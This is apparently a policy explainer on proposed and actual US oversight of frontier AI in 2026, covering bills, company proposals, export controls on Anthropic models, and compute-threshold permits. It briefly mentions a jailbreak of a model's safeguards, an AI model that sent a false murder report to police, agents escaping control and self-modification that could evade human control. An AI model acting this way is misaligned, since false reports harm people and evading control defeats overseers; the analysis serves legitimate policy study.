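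The government can stop a model only through an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This power covers frontier developers of every size. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew a final order. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. Violations cost up to $10 million a day.

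No clause in the bill limits the number of developers. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, described those who would have to comply as "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. It gives legislators several options for blocking dangerous models. Under one, an agency could forbid a developer to release further models until the developer corrected a violation, such as a missing risk report or an evaluation that found significant danger. Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to go through a court as one possible safeguard against abuse.

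The draft bill that Anthropic later sent to members of Congress would let the Commerce Department halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term danger on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would have to report such a danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relays reporting by Politico.

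Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One important difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model in use until a judge agrees to stop it. Waiting for a judge protects developers from a hostile administration but delays action if the danger is real.

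OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, before every frontier release. The center could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), a clause-by-clause analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the center's staff and tools. The blueprint would also require large developers to have an outside audit every year, but it does not define the threshold for "large".

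A group of senators discussed a looser arrangement than licensing in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would have to produce evidence, as they would for a license, but would not need permission first.

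### Bans on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would prohibit development above a certain level of capability without limiting the number of developers below it. It could still reduce the number of frontier developers, because some investors fund laboratories at a loss in the hope that those laboratories will reach superintelligence first, and those investors might withdraw.

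Regulators would also have to decide where the forbidden level of capability begins. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence as a system that can work on its own for long periods, can match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly evade human control. Before training a model, a developer would struggle to show that it will lack this potential for self-modification. If officials refused permission whenever they were unsure, a ban on superintelligence would in effect require a license to train any model near the threshold.

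### What newcomers would pay

The cost of compliance can only be roughly estimated until regulators write detailed rules. If a safety framework, reports on new models and a yearly audit required 20 full-time staff at $500,000 each, they would cost $10 million a year. A company that only just qualifies as large under the FRONTIER Act has spent $1 billion in three years, or about $333 million a year, so these duties would add about 3 percent to its spending. The registration fee should be small, since it only has to cover the cost of running the registry.

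Now suppose that a permanent assessor, the staff who answer its questions and stronger security cost a very large developer $100 million a year. The lowest annual spending in that tier is about $3.3 billion, so the extra cost for that developer would again be 3 percent. In the earlier example comparing caps and standards, the fourth developer left the market only when a standard cost each developer more than $500 million a year. Even if these guesses are several times too low, the FRONTIER Act would not reduce the number of frontier developers.

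A start-up would avoid most of these costs at first. Until it had both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over three years, it would only have to publish reports on its models and disclose incidents. It would then have 90 days to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register, which is a short time, though it could anticipate crossing the threshold.

Anthropic's framework has only one tier, so a company that spends just over $1 billion a year on research would have the same duties as OpenAI. It would need an outside evaluator, a risk report every six months, and a security program that could withstand outside attackers and insiders. If this cost $100 million, it would equal about 10 percent of the smaller company's research spending but about 0.14 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Compared with the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's proposals would therefore make it harder to stop a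 model and cost a mid-sized newcomer more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting to lock in its own dominance. Khan raises a similar concern about OpenAI's blueprint, arguing that its audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up reaching the frontier.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no financial threshold. Its minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, more than a company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's large tier spends on AI annually. Established developers could easily take part in the tests. The bill would be harder on small companies that substantially modify someone else's large open-weight model, because each of them would count as a developer.

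A shortage of assessors could unintentionally limit the number of frontier developers. A newly qualified very large developer would have 90 days to retain an assessor, and failure could cost up to $1 million a day. To monitor this risk, the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly government study of how many assessors exist and what keeps new ones out. Khan thinks government assessors might work faster and more independently than a private industry starting from nothing, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for all frontier developers, which would increase demand for assessors if Congress required them.

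An emergency order could do more damage than any of these fees. A provisional order followed by a final one would stop a model, and any modified versions the order didn't exempt, for up to 135 days. A start-up with only one model would lose all its sales, while a company with several would lose only some. But the Secretary needs evidence of an imminent catastrophe to issue an order, so orders can't be used routinely to reduce the number of developers.

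A licensing system that gave regulators real power to refuse applicants, such as Altman proposed in 2023, could reduce the number of developers, especially if it applied to training and required newcomers to prove their safety. A ban on superintelligence could also reduce the number by discouraging investors. The other proposals would make developers more open about their risks and give the government ways to stop a dangerous model, but most current developers could afford to comply.

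### After the midterm elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows no later progress. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further step as of September. Anthropic's text is a private draft and OpenAI's is a policy paper. Senators' talks on a duty of care had stalled by late September, when Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators would introduce a bill before the election.

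Since June, the executive branch has restricted model releases without a licensing statute, which commentators, including the Institute for Law & AI, call a "de facto licensing regime". Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let only the Commerce Department intervene in this way, and only under the procedures each sets out, at least where the reason is an imminent catastrophe.

All unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the next House and 56 to 44 in the next Senate. Senate Democrats would still need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that usually end debate. AP reports that President Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. Overriding his veto would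 take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Given those numbers, audits have better prospects than licenses. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, lists strong third-party evaluation among his priorities, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes emerging bipartisan support for stricter ideas, such as mandatory kill switches and bans on superintelligence, but the law firm considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

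Lau and colleagues think that states may move faster than Congress, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships after the election. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list doesn't include a state license to train frontier models, so if the act passed and a state then adopted one, the courts would probably have to decide whether the act blocked it.

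## US government approval of model releases since June 2026

While those bills sat in committee, the executive branch began to influence when frontier models were released to the public. This started in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model counts, give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it, and help officials choose those partners. An earlier draft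 allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals.

Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also warns that federal systems would hold sensitive details about many companies' models, which could attract attackers. The review could therefore increase the risk of theft, which supporters of a smaller field want to reduce.

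### The controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public after blocking it from cybersecurity work. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the central demand, that Anthropic get a license before giving any "foreign person" access to the models, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

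The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the order. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration issued the order only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find.

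Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) collects press reports that Amazon's chief executive had alerted officials and that the NSA had verified the jailbreak. Another report mentioned suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access. Hoefer cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that this last account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised it.

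On 26 June, Lutnick let selected American organizations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days. The German broadcaster DW cites a letter in which Lutnick listed conditions that Anthropic had accepted, including proactively looking for security problems.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

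OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested the limited launch. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. Twelve days after the release, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

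The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot compare how the agencies treat different developers or know what happens if a developer ignores an objection.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI) under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, which gives it until about the start of February 2027.

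It made its first concrete demand on 10 October, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber (*Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*). Developers had to tell federal authorities immediately when AI agents (systems that act on their own) got out of control. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police, and that the company had taken more than two months to inform them. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the force's warning that reporting and repairing such harm "is not optional".

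The legal force of that warning is doubtful. A week later, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* still described the force as considering mandatory reporting. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* likewise reports that the force's charter raises the question of whether the law should require developers to report security breaches. In November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI investigations and serve as Clayton's main contact at the department.

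These demands concern incidents, and complying with them should be a small burden for a developer. Standards could be a bigger burden for newcomers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security. A start-up might then have to meet standards that its rivals wrote.

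### What the law allows

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations that implement it let Commerce impose a license requirement on a company immediately by sending an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia had received such letters about chip sales to China as recently as the previous year. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the tool routine but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

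Lutnick cited one provision that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for that concern. But it finds no precedent for using these provisions to cover every foreigner regardless of country.

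Commerce must also show that Anthropic exports something when a user abroad types a question and gets an answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

- The model's parameters fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. Controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees.
- Some answers might count, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop those answers.
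- Remote use of the model is the weakest candidate. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

Mayer Brown adds that Commerce itself took the narrower view of remote access in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The government could reply that access gives away the technology because a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

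Even under the government's interpretation, export law gives it no power over training, or over a release limited to American citizens and permanent residents. Lutnick's letter cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. A developer that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans, but it would have lost its foreign customers and the help of some of its researchers.

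Published software is also generally exempt from export controls, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI. Export law is therefore poorly suited to restricting open-weight models.

Emergency powers would not clearly fill these gaps. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred presidents from using that act to block "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

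The memorandum discusses the Defense Production Act as it stood before a scheduled expiry in September 2025. That version allows the government to demand information from companies, and President Biden used the act to make developers report on training and safety tests. A president might also try to reserve chips for approved developers, but the memorandum describes this as an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act. It concludes that existing powers could not support a complete licensing system.

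Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on the order, and Commerce could still send a similar letter to another developer. Hoefer warns that such one-off decisions can add up to a rule that nobody has debated.

### Whether this is licensing

For 18 days, Anthropic legally needed a license to offer two models to foreigners. OpenAI faced no such legal requirement in June, but the Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, and that the export controls are now an implicit threat to every developer. In the center's view, the government decides what standards a new model must meet, who receives it early and when the public can have it. The center concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress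 to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly called the Fable order "the mandatory preclearance regime" that Trump's order of 2 June had "disclaimed".

The administration describes its policy as cooperation. A White House spokeswoman called the June order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI presented the limited launch as a short-term step toward wider availability.

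Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the best legal defense of the Anthropic order. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and when a jailbreak might expose dangerous abilities to foreigners, it is cautious to stop access before arguing about the technical details. That is a good reason for acting within hours, but it does not explain why the agencies kept the August framework secret, or why Commerce left rival models alone if, as Anthropic claimed, they could do the same things. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if such restrictions were lawful and necessary, the government should have applied them to many more models.

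"De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated the most capable American models that summer. It remains weaker than a licensing statute because no law requires developers to apply before releasing a model.

### Effect on the number of developers

Approving models one at a time does not cap the number of developers, and the established companies have kept releasing models. Zvi's November newsletter *AI #195* notes that Anthropic listed on the stock market the day the newsletter came out. The June order, which hit only Anthropic, evidently did not keep investors away.

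A newcomer is more exposed. A start-up that spends $1 billion a year and has only one finished model to sell would spend about $82 million during a 30-day wait, with no sales to offset it, unless the review ran alongside its own final tests. Anthropic was able to send technical staff to meet Commerce officials three days after the letter arrived, but a small company without contacts in Washington might struggle to do the same. A start-up whose models are weak at hacking would presumably avoid review at first, but the threshold is classified, so its investors could not easily predict when its models would need review.

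In the earlier example with four firms, each keeps only an eighth of its earnings after fixed costs, so the fourth leaves the market if delays reduce earnings by more than that. If a model sells well for only six months, a 30-day delay could reduce its earnings by about a sixth, assuming the delayed sales are lost entirely. When every developer waits equally long, many customers will wait too, and all four firms may survive. But if officials delay only one firm, its rivals can take its customers in the meantime.

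Officials have wide discretion over which developer to hold back. Anthropic suspects that no company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and argues that applying the June standard to everyone would halt new releases industry-wide. If so, officials could find grounds to act against almost any developer, including one that had displeased the president for other reasons. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, so critics suspected retaliation. But the warning reportedly came from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from harming it.

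There is no evidence so far that the approvals have deterred anyone. The Center for American Progress names no company that abandoned or postponed an attempt to reach the frontier because of them, although an example would have strengthened its case. This omission is only weak evidence that nobody was deterred, because founders who fail to raise money rarely announce the reason, and the think tank wrote only about two months after the Anthropic order.

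## Permits triggered by training compute

A compute permit would require developers to get official permission before training a model with more than a set number of operations, such as the 10^26 threshold in several US bills. The approvals of 2026 applied later, to models that developers had already paid to train.

### How a permit would work

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing permits in stages. Companies would first notify the government of each planned training run above the threshold. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, possibly a safety case, meaning a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. In the last stage a regulator would approve or refuse each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

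The regulator also needs to find developers that don't apply for a permit, and cloud providers and chip owners can help. Belfield wrote while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the government has since rescinded, was in force. He describes US companies as having to report large data centers and large computing jobs for foreign customers, and he would add regular usage reports and inspections. Under one proposal he cites, an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a late response may mean the chip is busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the customer's work stays confidential. The regulator could halt an unauthorized run and penalize both the developer and the data center.

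Cloud providers would have to know who their customers are, who controls them and how much computing they have bought. If a start-up rents 10,000 chips from each of three companies, each company sees only a third of the run, so the regulator would have to combine the providers' reports by customer and by the customer's owner. The number of reporting companies would be manageable because, according to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

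### Estimating a run

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the formula in the European Union's guidelines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak that the chips achieve.

Suppose a developer plans to use 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. An H100 performs at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit number format, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak, the total is

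40,000 × 8,640,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26

and the developer needs a permit. But past utilization has ranged from 20 to 60 percent. At 20 percent the same run comes to 0.7 × 10^26 and needs no permit, while at 60 percent it reaches 2.1 × 10^26. A developer could therefore avoid applying by making a pessimistic guess. The regulator could ask for measurements from smaller runs, which is how Thomson's developers estimated utilization for their largest model. It could also require notice at half the threshold, so that a run that goes better than expected doesn't cross the line unannounced.

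The law would also have to specify which chips count and which number format to use, because an H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Thomson's developers counted 32 chips that only graded the model's answers during training, which a less careful company might have left out.

At 40 percent utilization, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. That is less than 5 percent of the computing power that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American laboratories in Epoch AI's estimates, was using at the end of 2025, and about 2.5 percent of Anthropic's. A run of that size would be hard to notice at such a company, whereas a start-up that suddenly rented 29,000 chips would stand out. Inspectors using cloud records would therefore detect newcomers more reliably than established developers, unless they also examined the large laboratories'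 own logs.

### How many models would need a permit

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch estimated the largest training run of each future year from hardware spending, the price of computing and training time. It then assumed the other models would follow the pattern seen since 2010, with a few close to the largest and many far smaller. Its three scenarios differ in how much developers invest, how many notable models they publish and how many of those come close to the largest.

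| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

The median scenario had 10 models above the threshold by 2026 and 80 by 2028. Growth from 80 to 235 would mean nearly 80 applications a year. The actual workload could be larger, because Epoch counts only publicly known models and treats versions built on the same original training run, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, as one model.

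These are numbers of models, and a few developers train most of the large ones. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, of which 19 come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A permit office could therefore handle many applications from a small number of developers.

Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how accurate the projection of ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 has been. Epoch's older list has two such models, and a September 2026 copy of its main findings adds a third, xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The true number is probably higher, since all five American laboratories can now easily reach the threshold.

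The size of the largest training run is just as uncertain. xAI released Grok-3, trained with 4.6 × 10^26 operations, in February 2025. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year since then, as in Epoch's median scenario, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 operations by September 2026, ten times the figure for Grok 4. Either developers have not disclosed larger runs or they have used their computing power for other purposes. A permit system would settle the question for the regulator, because applicants would have to disclose their training compute.

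### Fixed and moving thresholds

Suppose a legislature sets the permit threshold at 10 percent of the compute used in the largest training run. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the threshold will equal 2.2 percent of the largest run after one year and about 0.5 percent after two. Legislators would have to raise the threshold 21-fold every two years to keep it at 10 percent. If they didn't, companies that nobody considers close to the frontier would soon need permits.

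Better training methods have the opposite effect. Epoch cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. After two years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 operations using between 4 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations, and would no longer need a permit.

How a permit's compute threshold should change over time depends on the permit's purpose. If the permit is meant to cover the leading developers, the threshold should rise as the largest training run grows, but if it is meant to control a particular danger, such as help with making biological weapons, the threshold should fall, because training a model with the dangerous capability takes less compute every year. A government that wants fewer frontier developers has the first aim, though it will probably justify the permit by pointing to a particular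 danger.

A dollar threshold falls behind the frontier more slowly than a compute threshold. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum training cost of $100 million. An amendment added the cost minimum to keep the law from reaching smaller developers as computing got cheaper. But Epoch AI found that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, so a dollar threshold set at 10 percent of the largest run's cost would be at 0.8 percent two years later.

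A law could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run, for instance at 10 percent of it. With that threshold, 11 models would need permits in 2030 in Epoch's median scenario. But developers have to know the threshold before they start training, and the size of the largest run may be secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and announce a threshold each year for runs starting the following year. Because the largest run would grow in the meantime, the regulator would have to set the threshold at 46 percent of one year's largest run for it to equal 10 percent of the next year's.

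The leading company would also have some control over who needs a permit. If it doubles the compute used in its largest run, the threshold doubles too, and some rivals would no longer need a permit. A regulator that slows the leader down would keep the threshold low, so more rivals would have to apply.

Ranking models by training compute avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. A law using that definition would always cover about the same number of models. But a developer can't know before training where its model will rank, so the method suits reporting duties better than permits.

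Refusing a permit would leave a developer in business but hold it behind the leaders. If the threshold were 10^26 operations and the best models used 10^27, a developer without a permit would need between 1.4 and 3.9 years to match those models through better methods alone, given the efficiency gains Epoch cites. By then the leaders would have better models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, so the developer would no longer be at the frontier.

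### Getting around the threshold

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Both conditions have become harder to rely on.

**Reusing models.** A developer can build on computation that someone else has done. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold. Three start from existing models: fine-tuning a smaller one (continuing its training on selected data), reusing its components, or expanding it. The fourth is to use more computation when the model answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute. If a law counts only the applicant's own computation, a company could download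 an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, improve it and never come near the threshold. Counting all the computation that went into the model would close that gap, but thousands of small companies that adapt large open models might then need permits. A workable rule would probably exempt minor changes, which officials would have to define.

**Reinforcement learning and inference.** Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pre-training. They then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked. When governments first adopted thresholds, the standard assumption was that pre-training took about 99 percent of the computation. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent and expected that share to grow. A law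 can easily account for this by counting the computation used in both.

Inference, the computation a model uses to answer, is a harder problem. Models that reason at length do better with more time, so a developer can gain capability after training. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing threshold rule attaches any duty to inference. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dozens or hundreds of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, although each could fall below the threshold. But if inference counted toward the total, a popular model would pass the threshold merely by having many customers.

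Some evidence suggests that the largest training run no longer necessarily produces the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. The article also describes large companies spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods. Epoch AI (2025) noted in a newsletter that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but expected GPT-6 to reverse that. A study from March 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that final training runs account for a minority of developers' research computing. A permit for final runs would therefore not cover most of that computing.

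This makes training compute a weaker predictor of how good a model will be. It is a smaller problem for identifying developers, because a company that can afford thousands of experiments can also afford a training run above 10^26 operations and will probably want one eventually.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. More companies may follow. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and will reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. To keep increasing training compute, developers would then have to use more chips at once, and spreading a run over several sites is one way to get them.

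A regulator that knows a training run is spread across several sites can add up the compute used at each. *The Closing Window* focuses on secret runs, in which somebody trains a dangerous model on several clusters that are each small enough to be legal. It suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their maximum size, which would mean monitoring many more people. Internet providers could look for the data traffic that distributed training produces, although a skilled group might disguise it. Intelligence agencies could also search for such operations directly.

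Secret training runs are a serious problem if permits are meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, but a smaller one if they are meant to limit the number of commercial frontier developers. A company that trains a model to sell it has to reveal the model eventually, and the regulator can then ask where the computation came from.

If a permit rule counts each company's compute separately, affiliates could avoid it by splitting a training run. One company could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and pass it to a sister company, which adds another 6 × 10^25. Neither company exceeds the threshold, but the model's total does. A rule that counts the model's total would cover this case, as well as partners with no common owner. A rule based on company spending would need another safeguard. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already treat related companies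 as one in several fields, for instance through the common-control tests in banking. They also expect such splitting to be obvious because so few companies are near the frontier. That seems right for large companies with known subsidiaries, but less certain for a network of investors who fund several laboratories.

### Rules that cover companies

Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) concludes that thresholds based on training compute "should not be used alone". It acknowledges that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute and that data center operators may be able to check the result. But it argues that compute predicts risk poorly because it doesn't reflect how a model is released or used. It suggests using compute, if at all,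 as an easy first filter to identify developers that may need closer attention.

They find thresholds based on test results or on a model's effect on the public more promising for safety policy. Such thresholds don't help much with a training permit, because the results and effects are known only after training. For a permit, the advice means adding a company test to the compute threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues also warn against generic measures of company size. A test based on the number of employees could miss DeepSeek, and perhaps even OpenAI and Anthropic, while including large firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which is based on spending on AI research and development, avoids most of these problems. It also works better with the shift toward experiments and reinforcement learning, because it counts that spending at every stage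 of development.

Spending is easier to audit than compute. Outsiders can only estimate either one, which is why Epoch AI's ranges for the five American laboratories are so wide, but a regulator could request cloud contracts and invoices and estimate spending much more accurately.

A test based only on a company's spending doesn't identify which run needs approval, and a company that spends just under $1 billion a year could still rent 29,000 chips for 100 days and train a model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss hybrids, such as a law that covers any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations or has spent $100 million on the computing for one. A permit system could sensibly require large spenders to apply for any run above a moving threshold, and everyone else to apply only for a run near the size of the largest.

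Regulators would still need discretion for cases that no formula fits. In the European Union, 10^25 operations is only the default test for models that pose systemic risk. The regulator may also consider other criteria, such as the number of users or test scores, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold misses. Brundage and colleagues note that a model trained on specialized data could score poorly on general tests but be dangerous in one field, and suggest separate thresholds for such models. They also raise the idea of letting technically knowledgeable officials grant quick exemptions, which might matter more to a start-up than the exact threshold.

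### Making chips conditional on oversight

As a stronger way to enforce permits, Belfield proposes that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only if it accepts oversight. Such control is feasible because many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies worldwide. This concentration also makes it possible to limit chip exports by country.

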